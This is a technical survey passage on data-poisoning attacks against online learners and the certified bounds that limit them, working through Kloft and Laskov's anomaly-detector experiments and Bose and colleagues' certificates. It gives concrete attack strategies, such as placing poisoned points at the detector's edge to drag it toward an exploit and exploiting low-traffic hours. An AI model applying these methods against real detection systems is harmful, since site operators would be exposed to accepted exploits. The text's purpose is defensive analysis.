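The greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack on all ten tasks. Because it had some effect on logistic regression, the code for that case probably scored the updated model, which the printed formula does not do.

These tasks are an easy test for an attacker who doesn't know the future data. If a dataset contains 200 points, an attacker who has made 1,000 random draws from it with replacement has seen more than 99 per cent of it. The streams also have no trends or correlations, so future points follow the same distribution as past ones. The experiments show convincingly that the attacker doesn't need to know the order of future points, but they provide weaker evidence about attackers who have seen little of the data or who face data that change over time.

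### A bound on the loss from a wrong distribution

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by planning with the wrong distribution. Let e be the L1 distance between P̂ and P, which is the sum (or integral) of |P̂(z) − P(z)| over all points z. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Suppose the running cost always lies between 0 and Cmax. Then an attacker who follows the policy that is optimal for P̂ incurs, from any starting state, at most

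γ Cmax e / (1 − γ)²

more than one who follows the policy that is optimal for P.

The proof first compares the cost of one fixed policy under the two distributions. Let Δ be the largest difference between these costs over all states. The cost of the current step is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the future. Part of it comes from averaging over the wrong distribution for the next clean point. Future costs lie between 0 and Cmax/(1 − γ), so this part is at most γ(e/2)Cmax/(1 − γ). The rest is the difference that remains after the next step, which is at most γΔ. Therefore

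Δ ≤ γ e Cmax / (2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, and so Δ ≤ γ e Cmax / (2(1 − γ)²)

The policy that is optimal for P̂ has a cost under P at most Δ above its cost under P̂. Under P̂, it costs no more than the policy that is optimal for P, whose cost under P̂ is at most Δ above its cost under P. The cost under P of the policy optimal for P̂ is therefore at most 2Δ above the optimal cost under P.

No policy can lose more than Cmax/(1 − γ), because total costs lie between 0 and that number. The bound is therefore informative only if e is less than (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this threshold is about 0.01, so the attacker's estimate must be almost perfect for the bound to be informative.

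A second version of the bound replaces e with the number of clean points n that the attacker has seen. If the stream draws from N distinct points, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

2γ Cmax / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2ᴺ⁺¹/δ) / (2n) )

For N = 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only when n, the number of clean points the attacker has, exceeds about 14 million. In the experiments the attacker had 1,000 clean points, which makes the bound about 117 times the largest possible loss.

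The situation is worse for continuous data, because the empirical distribution of a finite sample never overlaps with a continuous P, so e is 2 however many points the attacker collects. Zhang and colleagues therefore use kernel density estimation, which spreads each observed point into a smooth bump. The error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(d + 2s)), where d is the number of features and s is a constant that depends on how smooth P is. With s = 2 and 30 features, the attacker would need about 130,000 times as much data to halve the error. This result also does not apply to the planner in the experiments, which draws its simulated futures from the observed data, not a smoothed estimate.

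The evidence that these attacks are nearly optimal is experimental. The bound proves that the loss disappears as e approaches 0, but it is far too loose to explain results within 1 per cent of the clairvoyant attacker's.

### Why the bound is so loose

The bound uses an old argument from reinforcement learning called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof overestimates how errors accumulate. If two copies of the process, one with clean points from P and the other with clean points from P̂, share their random draws as far as possible, they separate with probability at most e/2 at each step. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ. The usual proof adds a new error at every step even if the copies have already separated, so the errors can add up to a probability greater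 than 1.

Counting each separation once gives a smaller limit on the difference for a fixed policy:

Δ ≤ Cmax [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)) ]

Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that this bound cannot be improved in general. It must still be doubled to bound the attacker's loss, and with γ = 0.99 the result is informative only if the error e is below about 0.02. That limit is twice what the weaker proof allows, but it is still tiny.

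The larger problem is that the L1 distance counts every error in P̂ equally, even though most errors barely affect the attack. If a stream draws uniformly from 1,000 points and the attacker has seen 1,000 draws, e is typically about 0.74. In the running average, however, the best policy depends only on the mean of P. With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, an attacker whose estimate of the mean is wrong by δ throughout the attack incurs an extra cost of 6.1δ². If the estimate comes from ten clean points and σ = D, the expected extra cost is about 1 per cent of the total cost. The bound is uninformative here because it must also hold for problems in which a rare point changes everything that follows.

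The structure of the attacker's problem also allows a better guarantee. Unlike most reinforcement learning agents, the attacker already knows how its actions change the world, and lacks only the distribution of an input that its actions do not influence. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) studies problems of this type, such as that of a shop that knows how its stock changes with orders and sales but not how many customers will come. It analyses the same strategy of planning on the empirical distribution and updating it as data arrive. Over K episodes of H steps each, the total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as H√(RK), where R measures how many independent ways the unknown distribution affects the problem. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes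 with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) similarly proves that the leading term of the loss depends only on the size of the uncontrolled part of the state, and that this dependence is the best possible.

For the attacker in the model of Zhang and colleagues, R equals N, the number of distinct clean points, because the next state contains the next clean point. The average loss per episode is then about H√(N/K), which falls below the largest possible loss once K exceeds N. With N = 1,000 and H = 100, that takes about 100,000 clean points, compared with the earlier figure of 14 million. This comparison is rough because it ignores constants and logarithms. The result also assumes that the process restarts after each episode, although a learner under attack does not restart, and that the planner solves the Bellman equation over a finite set of states. Wan and colleagues acknowledge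 that the computation still grows with the number of states, so the guarantee covers neither of the practical attacks.

The analysis also indicates how much harder the attack becomes if each clean point depends on the one before it. The attacker must then estimate a probability for every possible pair of consecutive points, or a million probabilities instead of a thousand when N = 1,000.

### Changing data and unknown update rules

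If the clean data change over time, a record that weights all past points equally becomes misleading. The planner can adapt by drawing its simulated futures only from recent points, although this leaves fewer points to draw from. A policy trained once before the attack keeps its old estimate. For the running average, this would be a moderate handicap. An error of one standard deviation in the mean raises the cost by about 10 per cent when σ = D, because the attacker still sees the current model and can correct for much of the error. Theoretical work on changing data has mostly focused on the defender. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, for example, studies how a defender should design the penalties in the learner's training when the tasks change and some of them are poisoned.

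Not knowing the update rule is a different obstacle, because the attacker can't predict what a poisoned point will do. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) deals with a related problem, in which a mediator pays a group of learning agents to guide them towards a desired outcome. The mediator knows only that the agents' learning rule belongs to a known set of candidates. When the set is small, the mediator can keep a probability for each candidate and plan with these probabilities as part of the state.

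An attacker could also use its attacks to learn how the learner updates. Suppose that the learning rate of a running average is either 0.1 or 0.01. If the attacker can see the model, a single update reveals the rate, because a point 10 units from the current average moves it by 1 if the rate is 0.1 and by 0.1 if the rate is 0.01. If the model is hidden, the attacker has to infer the rate from the learner's behaviour, and it may be worth sending a point mainly for the information it provides rather than the damage it does. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies this trade-off in very large populations of agents. The mediator does not know how the environment responds to the agents' actions, and must pay them to explore it while limiting the total payments.

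Many real attackers would see neither the model nor the clean data. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers models that keep adapting to their inputs after deployment. If such a model runs in the cloud, an outside attacker normally can't see its current weights or other users' inputs, and so would need substitutes for both parts of the state (θ, z) before planning an attack.

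*Learning to Attack* trains a neural network as a substitute for the learner. The network predicts which option a contextual bandit will choose, using only the descriptions the attacker saw and the choices that followed. Because the bandit keeps learning, the attacker regularly retrains the network on a sliding window of recent rounds. The attacker then looks for small changes to the descriptions that would mislead the network, in the hope that they will also mislead the bandit. In tests on three datasets, the attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as competing attacks. Like a greedy attack, it optimises one round at a time and does not calculate how the current change will affect what the bandit learns later.

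The same attacker uses a simple rule to ration a limited number of attacks without knowing future data. It scores each round by how likely an attack is to succeed, how much damage it would do and how well it would escape detection. If b attacks and m rounds remain, it attacks only when the current score is in the top fraction b/m of all scores so far. With 40 attacks left for 400 rounds, for example, the score must be in the top 10 per cent. If few rounds qualify, attacks go unused, b/m rises and the attacker becomes less selective.

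A rule of this kind can do almost as well as perfect foresight. Suppose the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the damage from an attack equals its score. An attacker who knows every score in advance picks the best 40 of 400 rounds and collects a total of about 38. An attacker who uses a fixed threshold of 0.9 until all 40 attacks are used collects about 36, and adjusting the threshold along the way should narrow the difference. Past scores are a less reliable guide when the attacker poisons a learner, because each alteration changes the model and therefore the value of every later opportunity, an effect this idealised example leaves out.

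## How limits on the attacker's share of the data bound the damage

An attacker gains nothing by forecasting future data against Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector, because the best poisoned point depends only on where the detector's centre is now. The detector is also simple enough for a proof that an attacker who supplies a limited share of the data can move the centre only a limited distance on average. The experiments and main formulas below are Kloft and Laskov's. The one-dimensional example, the numerical examples with a memory of 1,000 points or more, and the speed for a window that drops its oldest point are new calculations.

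The attacker sends points within the detector's fixed radius r to pull the detector's centre θ towards a forbidden point x† outside that radius. In the experiments below, x† is an exploit, an input that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code.

### The best single point

If the learner discards a copy of its centre for each new arrival, an accepted point a moves the centre by (a − θ)/n, where n is the size of the learner's memory. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from the original centre towards x†. The movement in this direction is (a − θ) · u / n. Because a must lie within r of θ, the movement is at most r/n, and only one point achieves it:

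a = θ + ru

An attacker who supplies all the data can always send a point on the edge of the accepted region in the direction of x†. After t such points, the centre's displacement d, measured in radii, is t/n. If x† is 1.18 radii from the original centre, the centre has to move 0.18 radii, which takes 180 points when n is 1,000.

### Long and short memories

The detector that Nelson and Joseph analysed in 2006 never discards a point, so if it starts with n clean points, the steps shrink from 1/(n + 1) to 1/(n + 2) and so on. The sum of t such steps is at most ln(1 + t/n), so a displacement of d radii takes at least n(eᵈ − 1) poisoned points, a number that grows exponentially with d.

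| Displacement needed, in radii | Points needed, fixed memory of 1,000 | Points needed, if the learner keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | about 19,100 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

A detector that keeps everything is also slow to follow real changes. Network traffic varies with the time of day and the programs in use, and after a million points a new pattern hardly moves the centre. Kloft and Laskov argue that such a memory defeats the purpose of learning online. A short memory lets the learner adapt, but it also lets poisoned data move the centre as easily as honest data does. They suggest a large n as a compromise, since doubling n doubles the number of points the attacker needs.

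The exponential protection from unlimited memory is also small when the attacker's target is close to the boundary. In Kloft and Laskov's experiments, the exploits lay at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary, where unlimited memory raises the attacker's effort by less than 10 per cent.

Changing which old point is discarded doesn't solve the problem. Discarding a random point gives the same average displacement of t/n. Discarding the oldest point makes the attack about twice as fast in the long run, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. Under this rule, the centre is the average of the last n points, so it lags half a window behind the newest one. If the attacker always places the newest point one radius ahead of the centre, the centre must move two radii per window.

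Discarding the stored point nearest to the new arrival looks safer because a cluster of poisoned points would mostly replace one another, but the attacker can choose which stored point to replace. Each stored point has a cell containing all positions closer to it than to any other stored point. For each cell, the attacker solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceptable position that would move the centre furthest, then uses the best of these positions.

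In simulations with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 features, the displacement still grew linearly. With few features, the attacker progressed about as slowly as against a learner that keeps everything, but with many features progress was faster than against a learner that discards a copy of its centre. Kloft and Laskov explain this with a rough volume argument. If n cells of equal size fill an accepted region of radius r, each has a radius of about r/n^(1/m), where m is the number of features. For n = 100, this is 0.1r with two features but 0.95r with 100, so in high dimensions the attacker can place a point far from the one it replaces.

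### A limit on the attacker's share

Now suppose that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ε, independently of the others, and that the remaining points are clean, with their mean at the original centre. For the moment, suppose also that the learner accepts every clean point. Measured in radii along the line to x†, the attacker's point is at d + 1 and the average clean point is at 0. The expected displacement after one more arrival is

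E[d′] = d + [ ε(d + 1) + (1 − ε) × 0 − d ]/n = d + [ ε − (1 − ε)d ]/n

The attacker's pull is always ε, but the clean data pull back harder as the centre moves away from them. The two balance at

d = ε/(1 − ε)

Starting from zero, the expected displacement after t arrivals is

E[dₜ] = ε/(1 − ε) × [ 1 − (1 − (1 − ε)/n)ᵗ ]

which approaches the limit from below. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data can move the centre 0.053 radii on average. With 20 per cent, the limit is 0.25 radii, and with 50 per cent it is a full radius.

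If the forbidden point x† is R radii from the original centre, the centre must move R − 1 radii, and the attacker needs at least a 1 − 1/R share of the data. For example, a point two radii away is safe on average from any attacker with less than half of the data. After stating the limit, the 2012 paper prints the condition for failure the wrong way round and measures the distance from the centre, but its table of results uses the distance to the boundary.

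The limit does not depend on n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 5 per cent, the centre covers 95 per cent of the distance to its limit in about 3,150 arrivals, of which the attacker supplies about 160. A learner that keeps all its data and starts with 1,000 clean points has the same limit but takes about 22,400 arrivals to get as close. With the attacker's share limited, a longer memory delays the damage but does not reduce its final expected size, which removes much of the conflict between security and adaptation. If the mean of the clean data moves, the centre can follow it, and once the centre has caught up, the attacker can still add at most ε/(1 − ε) radii on average.

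The attacker's advantage comes partly from the accepted region moving with the centre. If the learner instead accepted only points within r of the original centre, the limit would be ε radii. This would make a negligible difference when the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the data, but would halve the damage at 50 per cent. However, a fixed region would also prevent the detector from learning about honest traffic outside it.

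The greedy choice is optimal for the whole attack in this model, not just for the next step. If the attacker keeps sending points at the edge, a centre that is further along now will still be at least as far along later, whatever other points arrive. The limit therefore applies to every attacker with the same share of the data, including one who watches the learner and plans ahead.

### When the detector rejects innocent points

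The assumption that the learner accepts every clean point becomes less plausible as the attack moves the centre, because clean points on the far side may fall outside the radius. The learner then rejects the points that would have pulled the centre back most strongly.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the clean points are spread evenly from one radius below the original centre to one radius above it. After a displacement of d, the learner rejects a share d/2 of them, and the centre comes to rest only if

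ε = (1 − ε) × d(2 − d)/4

With ε = 5 per cent, the centre stops at 0.11 radii, twice the earlier limit. The right-hand side cannot exceed (1 − ε)/4, so if ε is greater than 20 per cent, there is no resting point and the centre keeps moving until the detector rejects all the innocent traffic.

To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov add a rule based on false alarms, meaning innocent points that the detector rejects. If their share exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning. Under this rule, the expected displacement is at most

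[ ε + α(1 − ε) ] / [ (1 − ε)(1 − α) ]

α appears twice in the bound because rejecting clean points has two effects. The rejected points no longer pull the centre back, which gives the factor 1 − α in the denominator. The mean of the remaining clean points can also be up to α radii closer to x†, which adds α(1 − ε) to the numerator. With ε = 5 per cent, the bound is 0.058 radii if α is 0.5 per cent and 0.17 radii if α is 10 per cent. When α is zero, the bound returns to ε/(1 − ε).

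In the one-dimensional example, the rule works far better than the bound suggests. A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent corresponds to a displacement of 0.01 radii, so the detector would stop learning almost as soon as the attack began. The rule is less sensitive when few clean points lie near the far edge, but then few of them drop out and the simple limit is nearly correct.

The proof assumes that the clean data are symmetric along the attack direction, so that returning to the safe state does not help the attacker. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for perhaps 24 hours and training on it only after checking the false-alarm rate.

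This rule has a drawback that the bound doesn't measure. Real changes in traffic, such as those caused by a company installing new software, also cause false alarms, so the detector may stop learning just when it needs to adapt. An attacker could also trigger the rule on purpose. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, distinguishes attacks that get malicious data accepted from attacks that make a system unusable. The false-alarm rule defends against the first kind but could make the second easier.

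### Experiments on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 web server requests, drawn at random from about 145,000 recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They also used 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The detector represented each request by how often each three-byte sequence occurred in it, scaled so that long requests did not count for more than short ones.

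The first test gave the attacker full control over a detector that stored 250 requests and discarded the nearest one. The displacement grew linearly, at about half the speed theory predicts when the learner discards a copy of its centre. Replacing 2 to 35 per cent of the stored requests was enough to make the detector accept an exploit.

The attack was slower than the theory predicted because an attacker has to send real requests and can't choose arbitrary points in feature space. Finding the byte sequence that best matches a desired set of counts is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov instead joined pieces of genuine requests in suitable proportions, and proposed hiding the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. This makes the requests longer and easier to notice. The theoretical bounds leave out such obstacles and so overestimate what the attacker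 can do, which is safer for a guarantee than underestimating it.

For an attacker who controls only part of the data, Kloft and Laskov calculated the share needed for each exploit from the exploit's distance to the detector's boundary. These shares ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a shorter account of the same work, concludes that needing this much of the data could be a serious obstacle on busy sites; it would be much less of one on a quiet site.

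They then simulated the attack for the furthest and the nearest exploit, using a detector that discards a copy of its centre.

| Exploit | Displacement needed, in radii | Predicted share needed | Attack succeeded at | Attack failed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 16% | 14% |
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 6% | 4.5% |

The agreement is close, although it covers only two exploits and about ten times as many arrivals as the detector's memory holds. The simple formula probably works this well because the data have many dimensions. Most clean points therefore lie roughly at right angles to the attack direction, so shifting the centre in that direction barely changes their distance from the centre. A point one radius from the centre, at a right angle to the attack, is only 1.016 radii away after the centre shifts by 0.18 radii, so few clean points drop out.

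In a separate experiment, Kloft and Laskov measured how far false alarms rise during an attack, and chose 0.5 per cent as a reasonable limit. They estimated the rate on 500 requests, so this limit lies between two and three rejected requests, and a real system would need a much larger sample. They present the simulations in the table as a test of the detector with this protection, yet attackers with 16 and 6 per cent of the traffic succeeded. The false-alarm rule therefore does not stop an attacker who has enough traffic. It also slightly weakens the guarantee, because the bound has to allow for some lost clean data. With α at 0.5 per cent, the bound rules out success on average only when the attacker's share is below 14.8 per cent for the furthest exploit, down from 15.2, and below 5.0 per cent for the nearest, down from 5.5.

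### Luck, quiet hours and a moving threshold

Kloft and Laskov write that an attack beyond the limit fails even with infinite effort, but their limit applies to the expected displacement, and the centre's actual displacement fluctuates around that value. Suppose n is 1,000, the attacker's share ε is 5 per cent, and the clean points have a standard deviation of half a radius along the attack direction. The displacement then has a mean of 0.053 radii and a standard deviation of about 0.012. By the limit, a forbidden point that requires a displacement of 0.08 radii should be safe from any attacker with less than 7.4 per cent of the data, yet the attacker with 5 per cent would probably reach it by luck within a few tens of thousands of arrivals. An attacker who can see the centre would know when to send the exploit.

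Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance and show that it approaches zero as n and the number of arrivals grow. Their simulation of the formula used n = 100,000, for which the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.001. A short memory is therefore still a disadvantage, because it increases the fluctuations even though it leaves the average limit unchanged.

The share ε also depends on how much honest traffic there is. If an attacker sends 50 requests an hour to a site that receives 950 honest ones an hour by day but only 50 an hour for ten hours at night, the attacker's share rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent at night. A detector with n = 1,000 would start the night with a displacement of about 0.05 radii and end it at about 0.4, more than twice what the furthest exploit requires. With n = 15,000, which is a whole day's traffic on this site, the peak would be about 0.1,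 low enough to protect against the furthest exploit but not the nearest. The memory should therefore be much longer than any period in which the attacker might dominate the traffic. Alternatively, the learner could limit how many points it accepts from any one source, if the attacker can't easily pretend to be many sources.

The assumption that the attacker knows the detector's state, by contrast, only makes the limit more cautious.

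Finally, the analysis assumes a fixed radius r. Kloft and Laskov keep r constant deliberately, because an attacker could also poison a learned radius. If poisoned points near the edge led the detector to increase r, the attacker could send points further out and pull the centre harder. The limit of ε/(1 − ε) radii would then no longer bound the actual distance, because the radius could grow. Neural network detectors also learn the features in which they measure distance, so a single poisoned point can change both the position of x† and the boundary around the clean data. Analysing such learners requires bounding the effect of every allowed point on the whole update rule, which is much harder than following one centre along a line.

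## Certified bounds against an attacker who adapts

Kloft and Laskov could prove their limit because the attacker's best choice is always a particular point at the edge of the accepted region. For most learners, nobody knows the best attack, and trying several attacks gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. A certificate is a proven upper bound on the damage that any attacker within stated limits can do, and proving one does not require finding the best attack. Bose and colleagues give what they believe is the first general method for certifying learners against an adaptive attacker, who watches the model and chooses each poisoned point accordingly.

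As before, their attacker proposes a point a from the allowed set 𝒜 at every step, and the learner receives it with probability ε. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of an adversarial loss L(θ). The calculations below for the toy attack and the running average are new, as is the general argument about noise.

### A linear program over long-run frequencies

A policy can be arbitrarily complicated, but it affects the average loss only through how often the learner has each model. Let ω(θ, a) be the long-run share of steps at which the learner's model is θ and the attacker proposes a. The average loss is then

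Σ ω(θ, a) L(θ)

Not every set of shares is possible, because the learner must arrive at each model as often as it leaves it. For every model θ′,

Σₐ ω(θ′, a) = Σ ω(θ, a) Pr(θ′ | θ, a)

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (θ, a), and Pr(θ′ | θ, a) is the probability that θ′ is the next model. For continuous models, integrals replace the sums. The shares must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The average loss and all these conditions are linear in ω, so the attacker's problem is a linear program. Its solution also gives the attacker a policy: at each model θ, propose a with probability ω(θ, a) divided by the total share of θ.

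This program has one unknown for every pair of a model and a point, so for a continuous learner it is no easier to solve than the Bellman equation. Its dual is more useful. The dual of a linear program is a second program, with one variable for each constraint of the first, whose solutions bound the value of the first. Here it has one number h(θ) for each model, and one number C for the condition that the shares add up to 1:

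choose h and C to minimise C, subject to

L(θ) + E[ h(θ′) | θ, a ] − h(θ) ≤ C for every model θ and every a in 𝒜

For any function h, the largest value of the left-hand side is a valid C, and the attacker's average loss cannot exceed C. The dual therefore gives a bound even if it is not solved.

### Why any function gives a bound

The proof takes only a few lines. Choose a function h that is never negative, and let C be the largest value of the left-hand side above. At every step of any attack,

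L(θₜ) ≤ C + h(θₜ) − E[ h(θₜ₊₁) ]

Take expectations and add these inequalities over T steps. Every value of h cancels except the first and the last, so

average loss over T steps ≤ C + ( h(θ₀) − E[ h(θ_T) ] )/T ≤ C + h(θ₀)/T

The last term vanishes as T grows. The argument never refers to the attacker's policy, so the policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bose and colleagues prove the result from the linear program and assume that the process settles into a long-run distribution. The proof by addition works without this assumption and also bounds the damage from an attack that lasts only T steps.

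Control engineers use a similar argument, named after Lyapunov, to prove that a system is stable. They look for an energy-like function that decreases along every path, so they don't have to calculate the paths. Here h must decrease on average at every model whose loss exceeds C, whatever the attacker proposes, so the learner cannot stay at such models for long.

In the toy attack on a sound, bent or captured model, a rough guess at h is enough to give an exact bound. The attacker minimises a cost, so the inequality is reversed and gives a lower limit on the average cost per step. If h is 0 for all three states, the limit is 0, because leaving a captured model alone has zero cost at that step. If h is 2 for sound, 1 for bent and 0 for captured, the limit is 1, which equals the best attacker's average cost, even though the true relative costs are 8, 4 and 0. Proving this limit only requires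 checking six combinations of state and action.

With the best possible h, the bound equals the damage of the best attack whenever the linear program and its dual have the same value. They always do when there are finitely many models and points. Continuous learners need further technical conditions, which Bose and colleagues assume when they state the exact result. The best h is the relative value in the Bellman equation for long-run averages, with a maximum in place of the minimum. In practice we have to search a small family of functions, such as quadratics, and the resulting bound is usually higher than the damage of the best attack.

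### A certificate for the running average

One example is a running average with η = 0.1 and clean data with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker supplies ε = 5% of the points, each within 3 of the mean. The squared error is L(θ) = θ².

Without an attack, the model fluctuates around the mean and its average squared error is η/(2 − η), or 0.053. An attacker who always proposes 3 shifts the model by 0.15 on average and makes it fluctuate more, which raises the error to 0.095.

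An adaptive attacker can do better by proposing 3 when the model is above the mean and −3 when it is below. If the clean data are symmetric, this policy is optimal, because the attacker's value function is then symmetric and convex, and the best point is always the one that takes the model furthest from the mean. For normally distributed clean data, the error is about 0.11. Reacting to the model therefore noticeably increases the damage, even though the attacker controls no more of the data.

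To certify this learner, try h(θ) = pθ². The worst proposal is again the allowed point furthest out on the model's side, and for this point

L(θ) + E[ h(θ′) ] − h(θ) = θ² + p( 0.014 + 0.027|θ| − 0.19θ² )

The expression in brackets is zero when the model is 0.352 from the mean. At that distance the total is 0.352², or 0.124, whatever p is, so no choice of p can give a bound below 0.124. With p = 6.6 the total is largest at this distance, so the best quadratic h certifies an average squared error of at most 0.124.

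This certificate uses only the mean and variance of the clean data, so it also holds for data that are not normally distributed. If the model starts at 2, its average squared error over the first 1,000 updates is at most 0.124 + 6.6 × 4/1,000, or 0.150.

The certificate is about 10 per cent above the damage of the best attack because the quadratic h treats the learner as if it could always be 0.352 from the mean. The learner actually fluctuates, and a push adds less to the squared error when the learner is near the mean. A more flexible h would bring the bound closer to 0.11.

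A bound on the average still allows occasional large errors. The squared error can exceed 1 up to 12.4 per cent of the time without violating this certificate, although it would do so far less often in practice. Certifying against an attacker who needs only one moment of large error, such as the one who wants an exploit to pass Kloft and Laskov's detector, requires a different L. If L is 1 when the model is beyond some dangerous distance and 0 otherwise, C bounds the share of time that the model spends beyond that distance.

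The example also assumes a filter the learner could not have, because rejecting points more than 3 away from the true mean requires knowing that mean, which the learner is still estimating. Bose and colleagues make the same assumption in their certificate for mean estimation. A filter centred on the learner's own model would move during the attack.

### Choosing a learning rate

A certificate can also help a designer to choose the learner's settings before deployment. Bose and colleagues look for the settings that minimise

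clean loss + τ × certificate

where the clean loss is the learner's long-run loss without an attacker and the weight τ sets how much the designer cares about poisoning. Both terms depend on the clean distribution, which an online learner doesn't know in advance. They therefore average the sum over a collection of similar distributions, a form of meta-learning, and hope that the chosen settings will also suit the real one.

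For the running average, this method always favours a slower learner:

| Learning rate η | Error without attack | Error under a constant push | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.482 | 0.540 |

As η approaches 0, the errors in the first column of results vanish, and the certificate approaches 0.15², or 0.0225, which is the damage from the average shift alone. The method does not capture the disadvantage of a tiny learning rate, because the long-run averages exclude the time the learner takes to reach the mean and are calculated for a mean that never moves. A designer who expects the data to change has to set a minimum learning rate by other means, or include changing data in the clean loss.

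### Does adding noise help?

For mean estimation, Bose and colleagues propose random noise as a defence. The learner follows

θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz + ηn

where n is normally distributed noise with mean zero and covariance S, which the designer chooses. They use a quadratic h with a matrix A in place of p, and their certificate is the solution of a convex optimisation problem.

In the printed formula, however, noise can only raise the certificate. S appears only in the term η² trace(AS). The bound is finite only if the matrix (1 − (1 − η)²)A − I has no negative eigenvalues, which forces A to be positive definite, so the trace is zero without noise and positive with it. In the running-average example, noise with variance 1 raises the certificate from 0.124 to 0.188 and roughly doubles the error without an attack, from 0.053 to 0.105.

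The algorithm for choosing S has the same problem. It alternates between finding the best certificate for the current S and finding the best S for the current certificates. In the second step, every term that contains S increases with S, so the exact solution is S = 0 and the algorithm should recommend adding no noise.

The appendix does not resolve this, and the version that Bose and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same theorem and proof. Both versions also contain two errors. First, the condition on A has a wrong sign, so no A satisfies it as printed. With the sign corrected, the formula gives 0.124 for the example above. Second, the learner's long-run covariance on clean data is printed as η²S, which would mean that a learner without noise has no error on clean data. The correct value is η(Σ + S)/(2 − η), where Σ is the covariance of the data. Neither correction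 makes noise useful, since the correct loss on clean data also rises with S.

A more general argument leads to the same conclusion without a certificate. Because the update is linear and the squared error is convex, the highest total loss an attacker can cause over any number of steps is a convex function of the current model. Averaging a convex function over noise with mean zero cannot lower its value. An optimal attacker who sees the model therefore does at least as much damage to the noisy learner as to one without noise.

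Yet Bose and colleagues report that noise helped in their experiments. They estimated means in 20 dimensions and compared a learner without noise, one with equal noise in every direction, and one whose noise could have any covariance. They chose the noise using 10 randomly generated normal distributions, then tested it on 50 more while varying the learning rate and the attacker's share. The learner whose noise could have any covariance had a much lower squared error than the one without noise.

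The published model cannot explain this result if the attacker responds optimally, as intended. The code may differ from the formulas, or the simulated attacker may have responded poorly to noise. Until someone explains the mismatch between the model and the result, the experiment is weak evidence that noise protects a running average.

Noise can also provide differential privacy, which limits how much any single data point can affect the distribution of a learner's results. Bose and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues on this approach, which gives statistical guarantees in some poisoning settings. Limiting the effect of single data points is a different goal from reducing squared error against an attacker who sees the model after the noise is added.

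### A linear classifier

The second learner in the paper is a classifier with labels y of +1 or −1 and inputs x of length at most 1. It combines the two into z = yx, so it classifies a point correctly when θ·z is positive. Its loss is the hinge loss with a penalty of weight ρ on large parameters:

max(0, 1 − θ·z) + ½ρ‖θ‖²

One gradient step gives

θ′ = (1 − ρη)θ + ηz if θ·z ≤ 1, and θ′ = (1 − ρη)θ otherwise

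A point that the classifier gets right by a wide margin only shrinks the parameters. The adversarial loss L is the average hinge loss on data the attacker cares about. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, a certificate of 0.2 would guarantee an average error rate of at most 20 per cent.

The penalty limits what the attacker can do. If θ starts with a length of at most 1/ρ, its length never exceeds 1/ρ, because each update shrinks it by a factor of 1 − ρη and adds a vector no longer than η. By the same reasoning, the poisoned points together contribute at most ε/ρ to its expected length, which does not depend on the learning rate η. With ε = 5 per cent, this bound is 16.7 for ρ = 0.003 and 0.83 for ρ = 0.06. A stronger penalty tightens the bound but also makes it harder for the classifier to fit clean data.

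Even with a quadratic h, the worst case is hard to calculate, because each clean point switches its update on or off depending on θ. Bose and colleagues simplify the problem in several steps:

1. They treat separately the cases in which the poisoned point does and does not switch on its update.
2. They replace the on-off switch of each clean point i with a number qᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. They replace each product qᵢθ with a new variable that satisfies only a set of linear inequalities, a method called McCormick relaxation.
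4. They take the dual of the resulting problem, which gives a convex minimisation that standard software can solve.

The second and third steps allow combinations that no real learner could reach. The bound therefore remains valid but becomes looser. In one dimension, for example, the inequalities for w = qθ are

−q/ρ ≤ w ≤ q/ρ and θ − (1 − q)/ρ ≤ w ≤ θ + (1 − q)/ρ

The inequalities give the exact product when q is 0 or 1. When q = ½ and θ = 0, the product is 0, but the inequalities allow any w between −1/(2ρ) and 1/(2ρ), which is ±167 for ρ = 0.003 and ±8.3 for ρ = 0.06. A weak penalty may therefore worsen the certificate both by giving the attacker more room and by making the relaxation less accurate. A designer who compares settings by their certificates may choose a stronger penalty than the real danger requires.

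The first step needs a single h that works for both cases, because an attacker can switch between them during an attack. A poisoned point that doesn't trigger an update has the same effect as a point equal to zero, which the other case already includes, so the h for that case works for both.

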